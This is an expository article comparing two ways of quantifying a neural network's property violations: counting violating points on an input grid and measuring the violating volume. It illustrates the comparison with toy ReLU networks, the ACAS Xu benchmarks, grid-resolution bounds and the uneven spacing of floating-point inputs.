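# Counting Grid Points or Measuring Volume: Two Ways to Quantify a Neural Network's Property Violations

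## What does it mean to count, or to measure, the inputs that break a property?

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network has a given property on every input in some range, or to find an input that violates the property. Its standard benchmark, ACAS Xu, is a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid a collision. Most verification tools report only whether a violating input exists. A smaller body of work quantifies how much of the input range violates the property, either by counting the violating points on a finite grid or by measuring the volume of the violating region of real-valued inputs. The two quantities often appear in the same paper under the same name, although they do not always agree.

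### Networks, properties and verifiers

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, t), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) gives each of these units a true-or-false variable that records whether the unit is active (its sum is at least zero) or inactive (its sum is negative). The list of active and inactive units for an input is its activation pattern. Inputs that share a pattern go through the same linear formula, and within a box of inputs they fill a polytope, a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities. A network with k ReLU units has at most 2^k patterns, so it is linear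 on each of finitely many pieces of its input space.

A property links a range of inputs to a condition on the output. The precondition P sets the permitted inputs, usually as a box with one interval per input variable. By convention, the postcondition Q usually describes the behaviour that the designers want to rule out. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) states the standard query as a network, an input domain and an output domain that typically represents unsafe behaviour. A violating input is a permitted input for which the network produces the forbidden output. A decision verifier returns SAT if at least one violating input exists and UNSAT if none exists.

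*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLU units and one output. The forbidden condition is an output below 0. For the input (1, 0), the two weighted sums are 5 and −1, which the ReLU units turn into 5 and 0. The final output is −5, which meets the forbidden condition, so this one input is enough for an answer of SAT.

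An UNSAT answer proves that a network satisfies a property, but a SAT answer shows only that at least one input violates it, not how many do. One of the ACAS Xu properties requires that "clear of conflict" never get the highest score when an intruding aircraft is distant and much slower than one's own. By the count of Marzari and colleagues, 34 of the 45 networks violate this property, and a decision verifier returns SAT for all 34. Marzari's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, computed the violating share of the permitted inputs for three of them and got 0.15%, 1.43% and 2.2%. The largest share is nearly fifteen times the smallest. Someone choosing among networks that all violate the property needs a figure like this, as does someone checking whether another round of training has made a network better or worse.

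### Two sizes for one set

Let Γ stand for the set of all violating inputs, that is, every x for which P(x) holds and Q(N(x)) holds, where N is the network. Marzari and colleagues define the #DNN-Verification problem as follows: given N, P and Q, compute |Γ|, the number of elements of Γ. They place it among the hardest problems in #P, the class of problems that consist in counting the solutions that pass an efficient check. Since a bare count means little without the number of inputs behind it, they mostly work with a ratio that they call the violation rate:

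VR = |Γ| / |{x : P(x)}|

Both quantities require a finite number of permitted inputs, so one keeps only the inputs that lie on a grid. The grid step is the distance between neighbouring values in one dimension. With a step of 0.01, the interval from 0 to 1 holds 101 values, so a network with two such inputs has 101 × 101 = 10,201 permitted points. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, 8,951 of these points violate the property, for a violation rate of 87.7%. The violation count of 8,951 depends on the grid.

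For real-valued inputs, the corresponding quantities are the volume of Γ and the volume fraction, vol(Γ) / vol({x : P(x)}). Volume means length for one input, area for two, and the analogous quantity in higher dimensions. Within one activation pattern of a ReLU network, a linear condition on the output is also a linear condition on the input. For the usual properties, Γ is therefore a finite union of polytopes, each of which has a definite volume.

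In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) define a verification problem in terms of this ratio. Their output set describes the wanted behaviour, and each property includes a proportion p. A network satisfies the property if the inputs that lead to wanted outputs fill at least a share p of the input region's volume. In one example, a network assigns a car's position to one of four parking lots. If the input region is the square of the first lot and p = 0.9, the network must label at least 90% of the square's area "first lot", so the volume fraction of the violating inputs can be at most 10%.

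Counting the elements of Γ is not useful when inputs are real-valued. A ReLU network is continuous, so small changes of input produce small changes of output. If the forbidden condition is "less than 0" and some input yields −5, then every permitted input close enough to it also yields a value below 0, and there are infinitely many of those. Under a strict inequality like this, |Γ| is therefore either zero or infinite, and a decision verifier already determines which. When |Γ| is infinite, the violation rate is undefined because it divides infinity by infinity. Quantifying the violations requires either restricting the inputs to a grid or replacing the count with a measure.

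When the condition that defines a violation includes equality, violations can exist and still have zero volume. For example, the one-input network ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) computes the distance between x and ½, so its output is "at most 0" only at x = ½. If that condition defines a violation, the count is 1 and the volume is 0, and a grid contains the violation only if ½ is one of its values.

A slightly larger toy network shows both sizes at work. Take two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

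N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The output is positive where x₂ exceeds x₁, negative where x₁ exceeds x₂, and zero on the diagonal. If outputs less than 0 are forbidden, the violating region is a triangle covering half of the square, so the volume fraction is 50%. On the grid with step 0.01, the triangle contains 5,050 of the 10,201 points, so the violation rate is 49.5%. If outputs of exactly 0 are also forbidden, the diagonal joins the violating set. It has no area, so the volume fraction stays at 50%, but its 101 grid points raise the violation rate to 50.5%. Each percentage is also the probability that a point drawn uniformly from the box or the grid, respectively, violates the property.

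### Where the grid comes from

Counting entered neural network verification with binarized networks, whose weights are +1 or −1 and whose inputs are strings of bits. Because k input bits give exactly 2^k inputs, there was no need to choose between counting inputs and measuring volume. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) counted the violating inputs of these networks in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications*, and *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) continues that work with approximate counts that carry a checkable certificate. Turning an ordinary network into a binarized one does not in general preserve its violating inputs, and Marzari and colleagues give this as their reason for stating the counting problem for networks in general.

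For networks in general, the grid is an assumption, which Marzari and colleagues make "without loss of generality". They argue that a computer represents numbers with a limited number of digits, so the grid can be as fine as the machine allows. They also say that their methods don't need a grid if the underlying verifier can handle continuous values. Their exact method splits the box until each part is wholly safe or wholly violating, then adds up the sizes of the violating parts, which can indeed be either numbers of points or volumes.

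These two defences treat the result as different quantities. If the grid consists of the numbers the machine can represent, the result is a count, but at a far finer resolution than any used in the experiments, where the step was mostly 0.001. If there is no grid, the method may still work, but it returns a volume fraction rather than the ratio of two cardinalities given in the definition.

The same group addressed this point more openly in a follow-up, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023). They say that in a continuous setting every non-empty set has infinitely many points, so they treat cardinality as "a proxy for the volume". ("Every" is a little too strong, since the example above has a single violating input, at ½.) They add that the set is finite again once it is discretized to machine precision.

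Their own illustration suggests how good the proxy is. Its safe region consists of two rectangles in the unit square, [0.5, 1] × [0, 1] and [0, 0.24] × [0, 0.49]. On the grid with step 0.01, these contain 51 × 101 + 25 × 50 = 6,401 points, or 62.7% of the total. Over the reals, their area is 0.5 + 0.1176, or 61.8%. The endpoints 0.24 and 0.49 make sense only on a grid, where the next values are 0.25 and 0.50; over the reals, the strips in between belong to neither rectangle. A difference of one percentage point is harmless in an illustration, but it would matter more for the ACAS Xu networks above, where the violating share is 2.2% or less.

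The meaning of "violation rate" has changed. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trace the term to ProVe, an earlier tool that splits the input box into smaller boxes, adds up the sizes of the unsafe ones and divides by the size of the whole. That is a volume fraction, up to the precision of the splitting. The definition as a ratio of cardinalities came later. Corsi and colleagues repeat the definition of the counting problem with |Γ| as its output, but advise readers to view the "number" of violations as a portion of the input space, because that space is typically continuous.

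Later work still uses the language of both counting and volume. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) state all their guarantees in volumes, but appeal to machine precision to argue that discretization does not compromise their procedure's soundness. Marzari's 2026 thesis keeps the phrase "without loss of generality" in its section on counting and the proxy remark in its section on safe regions.

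The claim that using a grid loses nothing is plausible, but these works assert it without deriving it, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. For it to be true, the violation rate on the grid used in practice would have to be close to the volume fraction. The values a machine can store would have to be evenly spaced, because a plain count gives every value equal weight, wherever it lies. Results about the difficulty of counting would also have to hold for volumes.

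### One framework for both

Counting inputs and measuring their volume can be stated as one problem in logic. Chistikov, Dimitrova and Majumdar (2014), in *Approximate Counting in SMT and Value Estimation for Probabilistic Programs*, start from satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), the task of deciding whether a formula about integers, real numbers or other objects has a solution. They give each variable's domain a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to subsets of the domain, and combine these measures into a product measure, just as width and height combine into area. They call a theory measured if the product measure assigns a size to the solution set of every formula in the theory, and that size is the formula's model count. For integers, the measure of a set is the number of its elements, so the model count is an ordinary count. For real numbers, the measure is Lebesgue measure, the standard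 mathematical notion of length, area and volume, so the model count need not be a whole number.

Their example is a condition on a number x between 1 and 10: there must be a y between 1 and 10 such that 2x + y ≤ 6. The smallest y allows the most values of x, and setting y = 1 gives 2x ≤ 5, or x ≤ 2.5. If x and y are integers, the solutions are x = 1 and x = 2, so the model count is 2. If they are real numbers, the solutions fill the segment from 1 to 2.5, so the model count is 1.5. The formula is the same in both cases, and only the domain and its measure change. The results still differ after dividing by the size of the permitted range, since two of the ten integers is 20%, while a length of 1.5 out of 9 is 16.7%.

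ReLU networks fit easily into this framework. The equation y = max(0, t) splits into two linear cases, where either t ≥ 0 and y = t, or t < 0 and y = 0. Joining these cases for all units with the precondition and the forbidden output gives a formula about the inputs that begins "there exist values inside the network such that …", much as the example begins with "there must be a y". The formula's model count is the volume of Γ under Lebesgue measure on the inputs, and the violation count under the counting measure on inputs restricted to grid points. The values inside the network are still real numbers in the grid version, so it mixes integer and real arithmetic, as Chistikov and colleagues also do.

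To turn a count of grid points into an approximate volume, one has to weight each point by the volume of one grid cell, because the count alone depends on the step. In a network with two inputs, halving the step roughly quadruples the count but leaves the area unchanged. Chistikov and colleagues approximate volumes this way, and they keep the error small by making the grid so fine that the cells on the boundary of the solution set have little total volume. *Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas* (Shaw, Sarkar and Meel, 2025) presents a newer tool that takes a related approach, and lists neural networks among its possible uses. For each polytope in the solution set, the tool computes the largest ball that fits inside and uses it to choose the number of decimal digits, so that thinner polytopes get finer grids. The required step therefore depends on the shape of the violating region,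 but the argument from machine precision includes no such condition, and neither does a fixed step of 0.001.

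## How does the grid step change the answer?

The ACAS Xu networks are too large for comparing the violation rate and the volume fraction by hand. For three very small networks, one can compute the volume fraction exactly and count the violating points at grid steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. These examples show most of what can go wrong when a grid replaces the real numbers.

### Three small networks

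The corner network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ½.

An output of at most 0 counts as a violation. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative here, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the violating inputs are those with x₁ + x₂ ≤ ½. They fill a right triangle in the lower left corner of the square. Its two short sides have length ½, so its area is ⅛ and the volume fraction is 12.5%.

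The band network has one input between 0 and 1 and computes

y = ReLU(x − 0.55) + ReLU(0.55 − x) − 0.04.

The two ReLU terms add up to the distance between x and 0.55. If an output below 0 counts as a violation, the violating inputs are those strictly between 0.51 and 0.59, which make up 8% of the interval.

The point network is ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), from an earlier example, and an output of at most 0 counts as a violation. Only x = ½ violates the property, so the volume fraction is 0.

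| Network and violation | Volume fraction | Step 0.1 | Step 0.01 | Step 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner, y at most 0 | 12.5% | 21 of 121 (17.4%) | 1,326 of 10,201 (13.0%) | 125,751 of 1,002,001 (12.55%) |
| Corner, y below 0 | 12.5% | 15 of 121 (12.4%) | 1,275 of 10,201 (12.5%) | 125,250 of 1,002,001 (12.5%) |
| Band, y below 0 | 8% | 0 of 11 (0%) | 7 of 101 (6.9%) | 79 of 1,001 (7.9%) |
| Point, y at most 0 | 0% | 1 of 11 (9.1%) | 1 of 101 (0.99%) | 1 of 1,001 (0.10%) |

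The counts assume evenly spaced, exact decimals, which floating-point inputs are not.

In the corner network, the rate starts almost five percentage points too high and approaches 12.5% as the step shrinks. With n steps along each axis, the triangle holds (n/2 + 1)(n/2 + 2)/2 of the (n + 1)² grid points. The rate therefore exceeds ⅛ by (4n + 7) / (8(n + 1)²), which is close to half the step for large n. Each further decimal digit in the step removes about nine tenths of the error.

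If only outputs below 0 count as violations, the points on the triangle's slanted side drop out. There are 6, 51 and 501 of them at the three steps. Dropping them doesn't change the volume fraction, as with the diagonal of the earlier toy network. The strict version also matches the volume fraction far better, because its count is always an eighth of a point less than one eighth of the grid. This is a coincidence of the triangle, whose two short sides add about as many points as the slanted side takes away. The strict version has no such advantage for the band network, where it counts 7 and 79 points at the two finer steps, while "at most 0" would count 9 and 81. Both are about one point away from 8% of the grid, which is 8.08 and 80.08 points.

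The choice between "at most" and "below" can change a volume too, if the network's output equals the threshold over a whole region. For example, ReLU(x − ½) is 0 for every x up to ½, so on the interval from 0 to 1, the volume fraction is 50% for the condition "at most 0" and 0% for "below 0". Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, observe that a network has only finitely many flat regions that can cause this, so a tiny shift of the threshold avoids the problem.

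The error is more serious for the band network. At step 0.1, the whole violating interval lies between the grid points 0.5 and 0.6, so a verifier restricted to that grid would return UNSAT for a network that violates its property on 8% of its inputs. The result also depends on where the interval lies. An interval of the same length centred on 0.5 would contain one of the 11 points, for a rate of 9.1%. For an interval this short, the coarse grid can give only 0% or 9.1%, whatever the true share.

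Experiments have found violating regions small enough for a grid to miss. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023), in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, tested a network with three inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden layers of 32 units. A million random samples contained no violation, but their exact method found a violating share of 0.00012%. With three inputs, a grid with step 0.01 has 1,030,301 points, about as many as the random sample, and its expected number of violating points is 1.2. A compact region of that size could easily contain none of the grid's points. A grid with step 0.1 has only 1,331 points, and the chance that one of them lands in such a region is roughly 1 in 600. At step 0.001 the expected count rises to about 1,200, and the grid is much less likely to miss the region.

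In the point network, the error is in the other direction. The count is 1 at every step, so the rate is always positive even though the violating volume is zero. If the violating point were ⅓ instead of ½, no decimal grid would contain it, and the count would be 0 at every step. A count of zero therefore proves the property only for the points on the grid, however fine the grid is.

### Why the rate settles and the count does not

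Each extra decimal digit multiplies the number of grid points by about ten per input. A violating region with positive volume gains points roughly in proportion, so its count grows without limit. In the corner network, the count grows by a factor of 63 and then 95, approaching 100. For a network with five inputs, the factor approaches 100,000. The violation rate falls towards 0 when the violating region is a point or a line segment in a square, since neither has volume. The point network's count stays at 1, and the line segment gains points at most about tenfold while the grid gains them a hundredfold.

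As the grid step shrinks, the rate converges to the volume fraction whenever the region consists of finitely many polytopes, as it does for a ReLU network with linear conditions on its output. Without some condition of this kind, the rate can fail to converge to the volume fraction. For example, the set of all points in the unit square with rational coordinates has zero area, but it contains every point of every decimal grid, so its rate is 100% at every step.

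The error comes from grid cells that lie only partly inside the violating region. At step 0.1, the grid lines divide the unit square into 100 cells. In the corner network, 10 cells lie wholly inside the violating triangle and its slanted side cuts through 5 more, so the triangle covers between 10% and 15% of the square. At step 0.01, 1,225 of the 10,000 cells lie inside and 50 are cut, which narrows the range to between 12.25% and 12.75%. At step 0.001, the slanted side cuts 500 of the million cells, and the range is 12.475% to 12.525%.

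Only the cells that the boundary cuts are uncertain, and their share shrinks as the grid gets finer because the boundary has one dimension fewer than the region. A grid with n cells along each of k axes has nᵏ cells, and a flat boundary cuts a number of them proportional to nᵏ⁻¹, so the uncertain share is proportional to 1/n for any k. The constant of proportionality grows with k and with the number of flat faces on the region.

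At step 0.1, the violation rate of 17.4% lies outside the range of 10% to 15% because the rate counts grid points and the range counts cells. A row of 10 cells has 11 grid points, and 40 of the 121 points lie on the edge of the square, with cells on one side only. A plain count gives these points full weight, which raises the rate here because the triangle sits in a corner, where edge points are plentiful. Testing the midpoint of each cell instead always keeps the rate within the range. For the corner network at step 0.1, the midpoint rate is 15% with "at most 0" and 10% with "below 0", because the slanted side runs exactly through the midpoints of the five cells it cuts.

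This edge effect can shift the rate by at most k/(n + 1), where k is the number of inputs and n is the number of steps per axis. Every grid point is the lowest corner of one cell, except the points on the upper faces of the box, which make up at most that share of the grid. The rest of the error comes from cells that the boundary cuts or touches. The limit is 18% for two inputs and 10 steps per axis, and 0.5% for five inputs and 1,000 steps per axis. An error of 0.5% is small compared with a violation rate of 50%, but it is larger than 0.15%, the smallest exact figure so far for an ACAS Xu network.

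Using cells of equal size to measure a region is inefficient because most of them lie far from the boundary. Boetius and colleagues repeatedly split only undecided boxes. For each box, their tool computes guaranteed limits on the network's output. If these limits show that every input in the box violates the property, the tool adds the box's volume to a lower bound. If they show that no input does, it subtracts the volume from an upper bound. Otherwise the box is undecided, and the tool may split it. The gap between the two bounds is the total volume of the undecided boxes, which are those the boundary cuts through and those whose computed limits are still too loose.

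For the ACAS Xu network with a violating share of 1.43%, the bounds were 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, 0.61% and 2.26% after one minute, and 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. The gap shrank from 2.75 percentage points to 0.63. Boetius and colleagues prove that the two bounds converge to the true value if the set of inputs exactly at the threshold has probability zero, which excludes the flat regions described above. After an hour, the gap was still almost half as large as the violating share, so convergence in the limit is little guide to the precision of any particular run.

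### How fine the grid would have to be

For a guarantee in advance, one needs a bound on the number of cut cells that does not depend on knowing the region. Chistikov and colleagues take one from Dyer and Frieze, who studied the volume of polytopes. It concerns hyperplanes, the flat surfaces with one dimension fewer than the space around them, such as lines in a square or planes in a cube. Suppose that m hyperplanes in k dimensions contain the whole boundary of the region, and that the volume may be wrong by at most a share γ of the whole box. This is an additive error: γ = 0.01 means one percentage point of the box, however small the region. Dividing each axis into

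s = 2mk² / γ

equal parts then ensures that the cut cells fill at most half of γ. Chistikov and colleagues reserve the other half for the error of the randomized method with which they count the cells.

With m = 50, k = 5 and γ = 0.01, the formula requires 250,000 parts per axis, or about 10²⁷ cells in all. The usual step of 0.001 gives only 1,000 parts on an axis of length 1. Solving the formula for γ with s = 1,000 gives 2.5, an error of up to 250% of the box, so the bound guarantees nothing at that step.

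A step of 0.001 may still be useful, because the bound covers the worst possible arrangement of hyperplanes. A similar bound follows from an elementary argument. For each hyperplane, the cells can be grouped into columns along the axis in which the hyperplane's equation has its largest coefficient. Across the base of a column, the hyperplane rises by at most k − 1 cell heights, so it passes through the interior of at most k cells in that column. There are sᵏ⁻¹ columns, so one hyperplane cuts at most a share k/s of all cells, and m hyperplanes cut at most mk/s. Keeping this share below half of γ takes 2mk/γ parts per axis, which is 50,000 for the same example. The factor k² in the quoted formula is therefore larger than necessary.

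Even the smaller figure is calculated as if every hyperplane ran through the entire box at the least favourable angle and every cut cell were wholly wrong. A face of a violating region usually occupies only part of its hyperplane, and the errors from cut cells partly cancel because some make the estimate too high and others make it too low. For the corner network, with one line, two dimensions and γ = 0.01, the quoted formula gives 800 parts per axis, but the cut cells already meet the target at 100.

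Because the error is additive, however, small violation rates require a finer grid. An error of one percentage point is more than six times as large as a violating share of 0.15%. Estimating that share to within a tenth of its value requires γ = 0.00015, for which the formula gives almost 17 million parts per axis.

The number m is also much harder to find for a network than for a polytope. The boundary of the violating region lies where the output crosses its threshold. On each linear piece of the network, this boundary is part of a hyperplane, but the hyperplane generally changes from one piece to the next, so m can be as large as the number of pieces. The corner network has one piece, and its m is 1. A single hidden layer of 50 units can divide a five-dimensional input space into as many as 2,369,936 pieces. If the threshold crossed all of them, the formula would require about 12 billion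 parts per axis for an error of one percentage point. The m = 50 in the example above is therefore a modest value, and it does not represent the width of a layer.

Deeper layers add to the difficulty, because a unit in the second layer switches on and off along a surface that bends wherever it meets a fold from the first. The ACAS Xu networks have six hidden layers of 50 units each, and their architecture alone gives only upper bounds on m that are too large to be useful, such as the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns. A property may also place several conditions on the output. For "clear of conflict" to be the highest of five scores, it must exceed the other four, which gives up to four hyperplanes per piece. The true m may be far smaller than these bounds, but finding it requires examining the pieces themselves.

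Chistikov and colleagues also cover formulas with hidden variables, such as the values inside a network. For these formulas, their bound replaces m with 2 to the power of m̄ + 2k, where m̄ is the number of elementary conditions in the formula. A network with 300 units and at least one condition for each unit then needs a grid with more than 10⁹⁰ parts per axis. No method could visit that many cells one by one, but theirs can use the grid in principle because the solver handles the index of a cell as a string of a few hundred bits and never lists the cells.

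### The grid of an ACAS Xu property

The "clear of conflict" property discussed earlier, φ2, permits inputs within a five-dimensional box. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a verification platform, lists the limits of this box in normalised units for φ1, which has the same input conditions. According to DNNV's *Examples*, the documentation of another verification tool, each input is normalised by subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed range, which is 60,261 feet for the distance. The table shows how many multiples of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001 fall within the limits, and the physical size of a step of 0.001.

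| Input | Normalised limits | One digit | Three digits | Five digits | Step of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 0.6 to 0.67986 | 1 | 80 | 7,986 | 60 feet |
| Angle to intruder | −0.5 to 0.5 | 11 | 1,001 | 100,001 | 0.36° |
| Heading of intruder | −0.5 to 0.5 | 11 | 1,001 | 100,001 | 0.36° |
| Own speed | 0.45 to 0.5 | 1 | 51 | 5,001 | 1.1 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | −0.5 to −0.45 | 1 | 51 | 5,001 | 1.2 feet per second |
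| Whole grid | | 121 | 208,496,368,080 | about 2 × 10²¹ | |

The box is very thin in three of its five directions, the distance and the two speeds. A one-digit grid has only one value for each of these, so all 121 of its points have the intruder at a standstill at the smallest permitted distance and one's own aircraft at top speed. Any rate computed on this grid describes a two-dimensional slice at the edge of the box. The three-digit grid is far better, but it still has only 51 values for each speed, and about 9% of its points lie on the surface of the box, where a plain count gives them too much weight.

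Normalisation affects the count because it changes the size of the grid step. Three decimal digits mean a step of 60 feet in distance after normalisation, but would mean a thousandth of a foot before it. The volume fraction is the same in normalised units as in feet and radians, because subtracting a mean and dividing by a range changes all volumes by the same factor.

In the paper that defined the counting problem, Marzari and colleagues varied the step on φ2 by running CountingProVe, their randomized counter, with inputs rounded to one, three and five decimal digits. CountingProVe returns an interval that contains the violation rate with at least 99% confidence. The intervals averaged 64.8 percentage points wide with one digit, 2.83 with three and 2.2 with five, and the runs took about 213, 242 and 315 minutes, respectively. They conclude that coarser grids are faster but less accurate,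 and they settle on three digits as a good balance.

These widths measure the counter's uncertainty, not the gap between the violation rate and the volume fraction. CountingProVe samples violating points, splits the box so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. After many splits, it counts the violations in the small remaining box exactly and scales the result back up. It then reduces the estimate by a safety factor and keeps the lowest of several hundred runs as a lower bound. It gets the upper bound by applying the same procedure to the safe points. The width of the interval thus depends heavily on the settings. On a network with two inputs and a known rate of 55.22%, Marzari and colleagues left the grid unchanged and varied only the safety factor and the number of runs, and the width rose from 3.37 to 64.96 percentage points. The larger width is almost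 the same as the width for one-digit rounding on φ2.

The one-digit result is odd in another way. If one-digit rounding means the multiples of 0.1 inside the box, a computer could evaluate the network at all 121 points in a fraction of a second and report the exact rate. The run instead took three and a half hours and left an uncertainty of 65 percentage points, which makes sense only if the procedure used the rounding in some other way. Running time rises by only about half from one digit to five, which fits a method that splits regions instead of visiting points. In either case, the experiment does not show how far the rate at a given step is from the volume fraction.

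The violating shares already quoted for three of the ACAS Xu networks allow a rough check of that gap. Marzari and colleagues obtained these shares as volumes in their work on scaling. The table lists them beside the intervals that CountingProVe returned for the same networks in the earlier paper, which used a step of 0.001.

| ACAS Xu network | Interval for the violation rate, step 0.001 | Violating share by volume |
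|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.3% to 3.61% | 1.43% |
| 4.9 | 0.10% to 2.61% | 0.15% |
| 5.8 | 1.96% to 4.65% | 2.2% |

All three volumes lie inside the intervals, so these results don't suggest that the three-digit grid is misleading. But the test is weak, because for network 4.9 even a violation rate seventeen times the volume fraction would have passed.

The paper that defined the problem also converts a violation rate into a count. For network 2.7, CountingProVe gave a lower bound of 2.35% on the rate, which Marzari and colleagues say amounts to at least 23,547 violating points with three decimal digits. That figure is 2.35% of 1,002,001, or 1,001 × 1,001, the size of a three-digit grid over two inputs that each span an interval of length 1. The two angles in φ2 fit that description, but the box also has 80 values for the distance and 51 for each speed, so the full grid is 208,080 times as large.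 On that grid, 2.35% is about 4.9 billion violating points. "At least 23,547" is still true, but it is too low by five orders of magnitude. With five digits, the same rate would give about 4.7 × 10¹⁹ points.

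## What changes when the inputs are floating-point numbers?

A finer grid usually brings the violation rate closer to the volume fraction, so Marzari and colleagues propose using the finest grid a computer can represent. This works if the grid is evenly spaced, but most neural networks take floating-point inputs, which are much closer together near 0 than near 1. A plain count over all of them can therefore differ from the volume fraction by many orders of magnitude.

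### How a computer spaces its numbers

PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main machine-learning libraries, use 32-bit floating-point numbers by default, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. The format works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, 8 bits hold an exponent E, and 23 bits hold a whole number k between 0 and 2²³ − 1. Together they represent

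± (1 + k/2²³) × 2ᴱ.

The factor in parentheses, the significand, lies between 1 and 2 and supplies the digits, while the exponent sets the scale. Zero and some extremely small numbers follow a slightly different rule.

With E = −1, the values run from 0.5 to just below 1 in steps of 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. With E = −2, the same number of values covers the range from 0.25 to 0.5, so the steps are half as wide. The textbook chapter *Floating-point numbers* illustrates the pattern with two bits for k, so that the values from 1 up to 2 are 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. Doubling them gives all the values from 2 up to 4, and halving them gives all the values from 0.5 up to 1.

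The 32-bit format has 126 such ranges between 0 and 1, and the block of extremely small numbers adds one more. Saad and Lee (2025), in *Random Variate Generation with Formal Guarantees*, prove that a format with e exponent bits and m bits for k has (2ᵉ⁻¹ − 1) × 2ᵐ values from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For the 32-bit format, that is 127 × 2²³ = 1,065,353,216. Goualard (2020), in *Generating Random Floating-Point Numbers by Dividing Integers*, gets the same number and adds that almost a quarter of all finite values in a format lie in this interval.

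| Part of the interval from 0 to 1 | Share of the length | 32-bit values | Share of the values | Gap between values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 50% | 8,388,608 | 0.79% | 2⁻²⁴ |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25% | 8,388,608 | 0.79% | 2⁻²⁵ |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 12.5% | 8,388,608 | 0.79% | 2⁻²⁶ |
| 0 to 0.125 | 12.5% | 1,040,187,392 | 97.6% | 2⁻²⁷ or less |

### A plain count over every representable input

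Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) − ½ for inputs from 0 up to 1, and an output of 0 or more counts as a violation. Inputs from 0.5 upwards violate the property, so the volume fraction is 50%. But only 1 in 127 of the representable inputs is in that range, so the violation rate over representable inputs is 0.79%. Subtracting ½ in floating point never gives the wrong sign, so the difference comes entirely from the uneven spacing of the inputs.

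If outputs below 0 are forbidden instead, the volume fraction is still 50%, but the violation rate is 99.2%. Half of all the 32-bit values between 0 and 1 are smaller than 8.2 × 10⁻²⁰, so a network that failed only on those would have a violation rate of 50% and a volume fraction of practically zero.

With several inputs, the shares multiply. Suppose a network has five inputs between 0 and 1 and fails exactly when all five are at least 0.5. The volume fraction is 1/32, or about 3%. The violation rate is 1/127⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is a billion times smaller.

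A plain count of floating-point values in effect measures the inputs on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.5 to 1 contains as many values as the range from 0.25 to 0.5, or the range from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹. Very few properties need such a scale. In the box of the ACAS Xu property φ2, the 32-bit values for the distance and the two speeds happen to be evenly spaced, but the two angles run from −0.5 to 0.5. For each angle, 117 of every 126 representable values lie within about 0.35° of zero. About 86% of all representable inputs therefore describe an intruder almost exactly ahead and flying in almost exactly the same direction as one's own aircraft. Such encounters make up 0.0004% of the box by volume.

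The rate also depends on where zero lies. In the one-input example, adding 1 to every input and adjusting the network to match moves the box to the range from 1 to 2 and the violating part to the range from 1.5 to 2. The network's behaviour and the volume fraction stay the same, but the 32-bit values between 1 and 2 are evenly spaced, so the violation rate rises from 0.79% to 50%. Multiplying the shifted inputs by 1.5 moves the box to the range from 1.5 to 3 and the violating part to the range from 2.25 to 3. The gap between values doubles at 2, so the rate drops to 37.5%. Normalisation shifts and rescales inputs in this way, so on floating-point inputs it can change the rate as well as the count.

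### Weights that restore the volume

Weighting each value by the gap between it and the next one recovers the volume. Between 0.5 and 1 there are 2²³ values with a gap of 2⁻²⁴ each, so their weights add up to exactly ½. With several inputs, a point's weight is the product of its gaps, so the weights in the five-input example add up to 1/32, the correct volume.

The same weights appear in work on random numbers, because a program that draws uniformly from an interval has to return widely spaced values more often. *Reconditioning your quantile function* (2017) divides the unit interval into ranges from 2⁻ᵏ to 2⁻ᵏ⁺¹, each of width 2⁻ᵏ. A faithful generator must therefore pick the top range half of the time, the next a quarter of the time, and so on. Saad and Lee demonstrate this with an 8-bit format that has 60 values from 0 up to 1, only four of them at 0.5 or above. In ten million draws, their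 generator returned each of these four values about 1.25 million times and 0 just 164 times.

A comment in *random real*, the source code of another generator, gives a slightly different rule, in which a value's probability is the length of the set of real numbers that round to it. With rounding to the nearest value, the endpoints 0 and 1 each get only the half-cell inside the interval. This also corrects the excess weight that a plain count gives to points on the edge of the box.

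The weighted count can be very accurate. Every multiple of 2⁻²⁴ between 0 and 1 is a 32-bit floating-point value, so each cell between neighbouring values fits inside a cell of an even grid with 2²⁴ steps per axis. By the bound derived earlier, the cells cut by 50 hyperplanes in five dimensions fill at most 0.0015% of the box. In the worst case, the boundary has a separate hyperplane for each of the 2,369,936 pieces that a layer of 50 units can create. The bound is then 71%, which is too loose to be useful even at machine precision.

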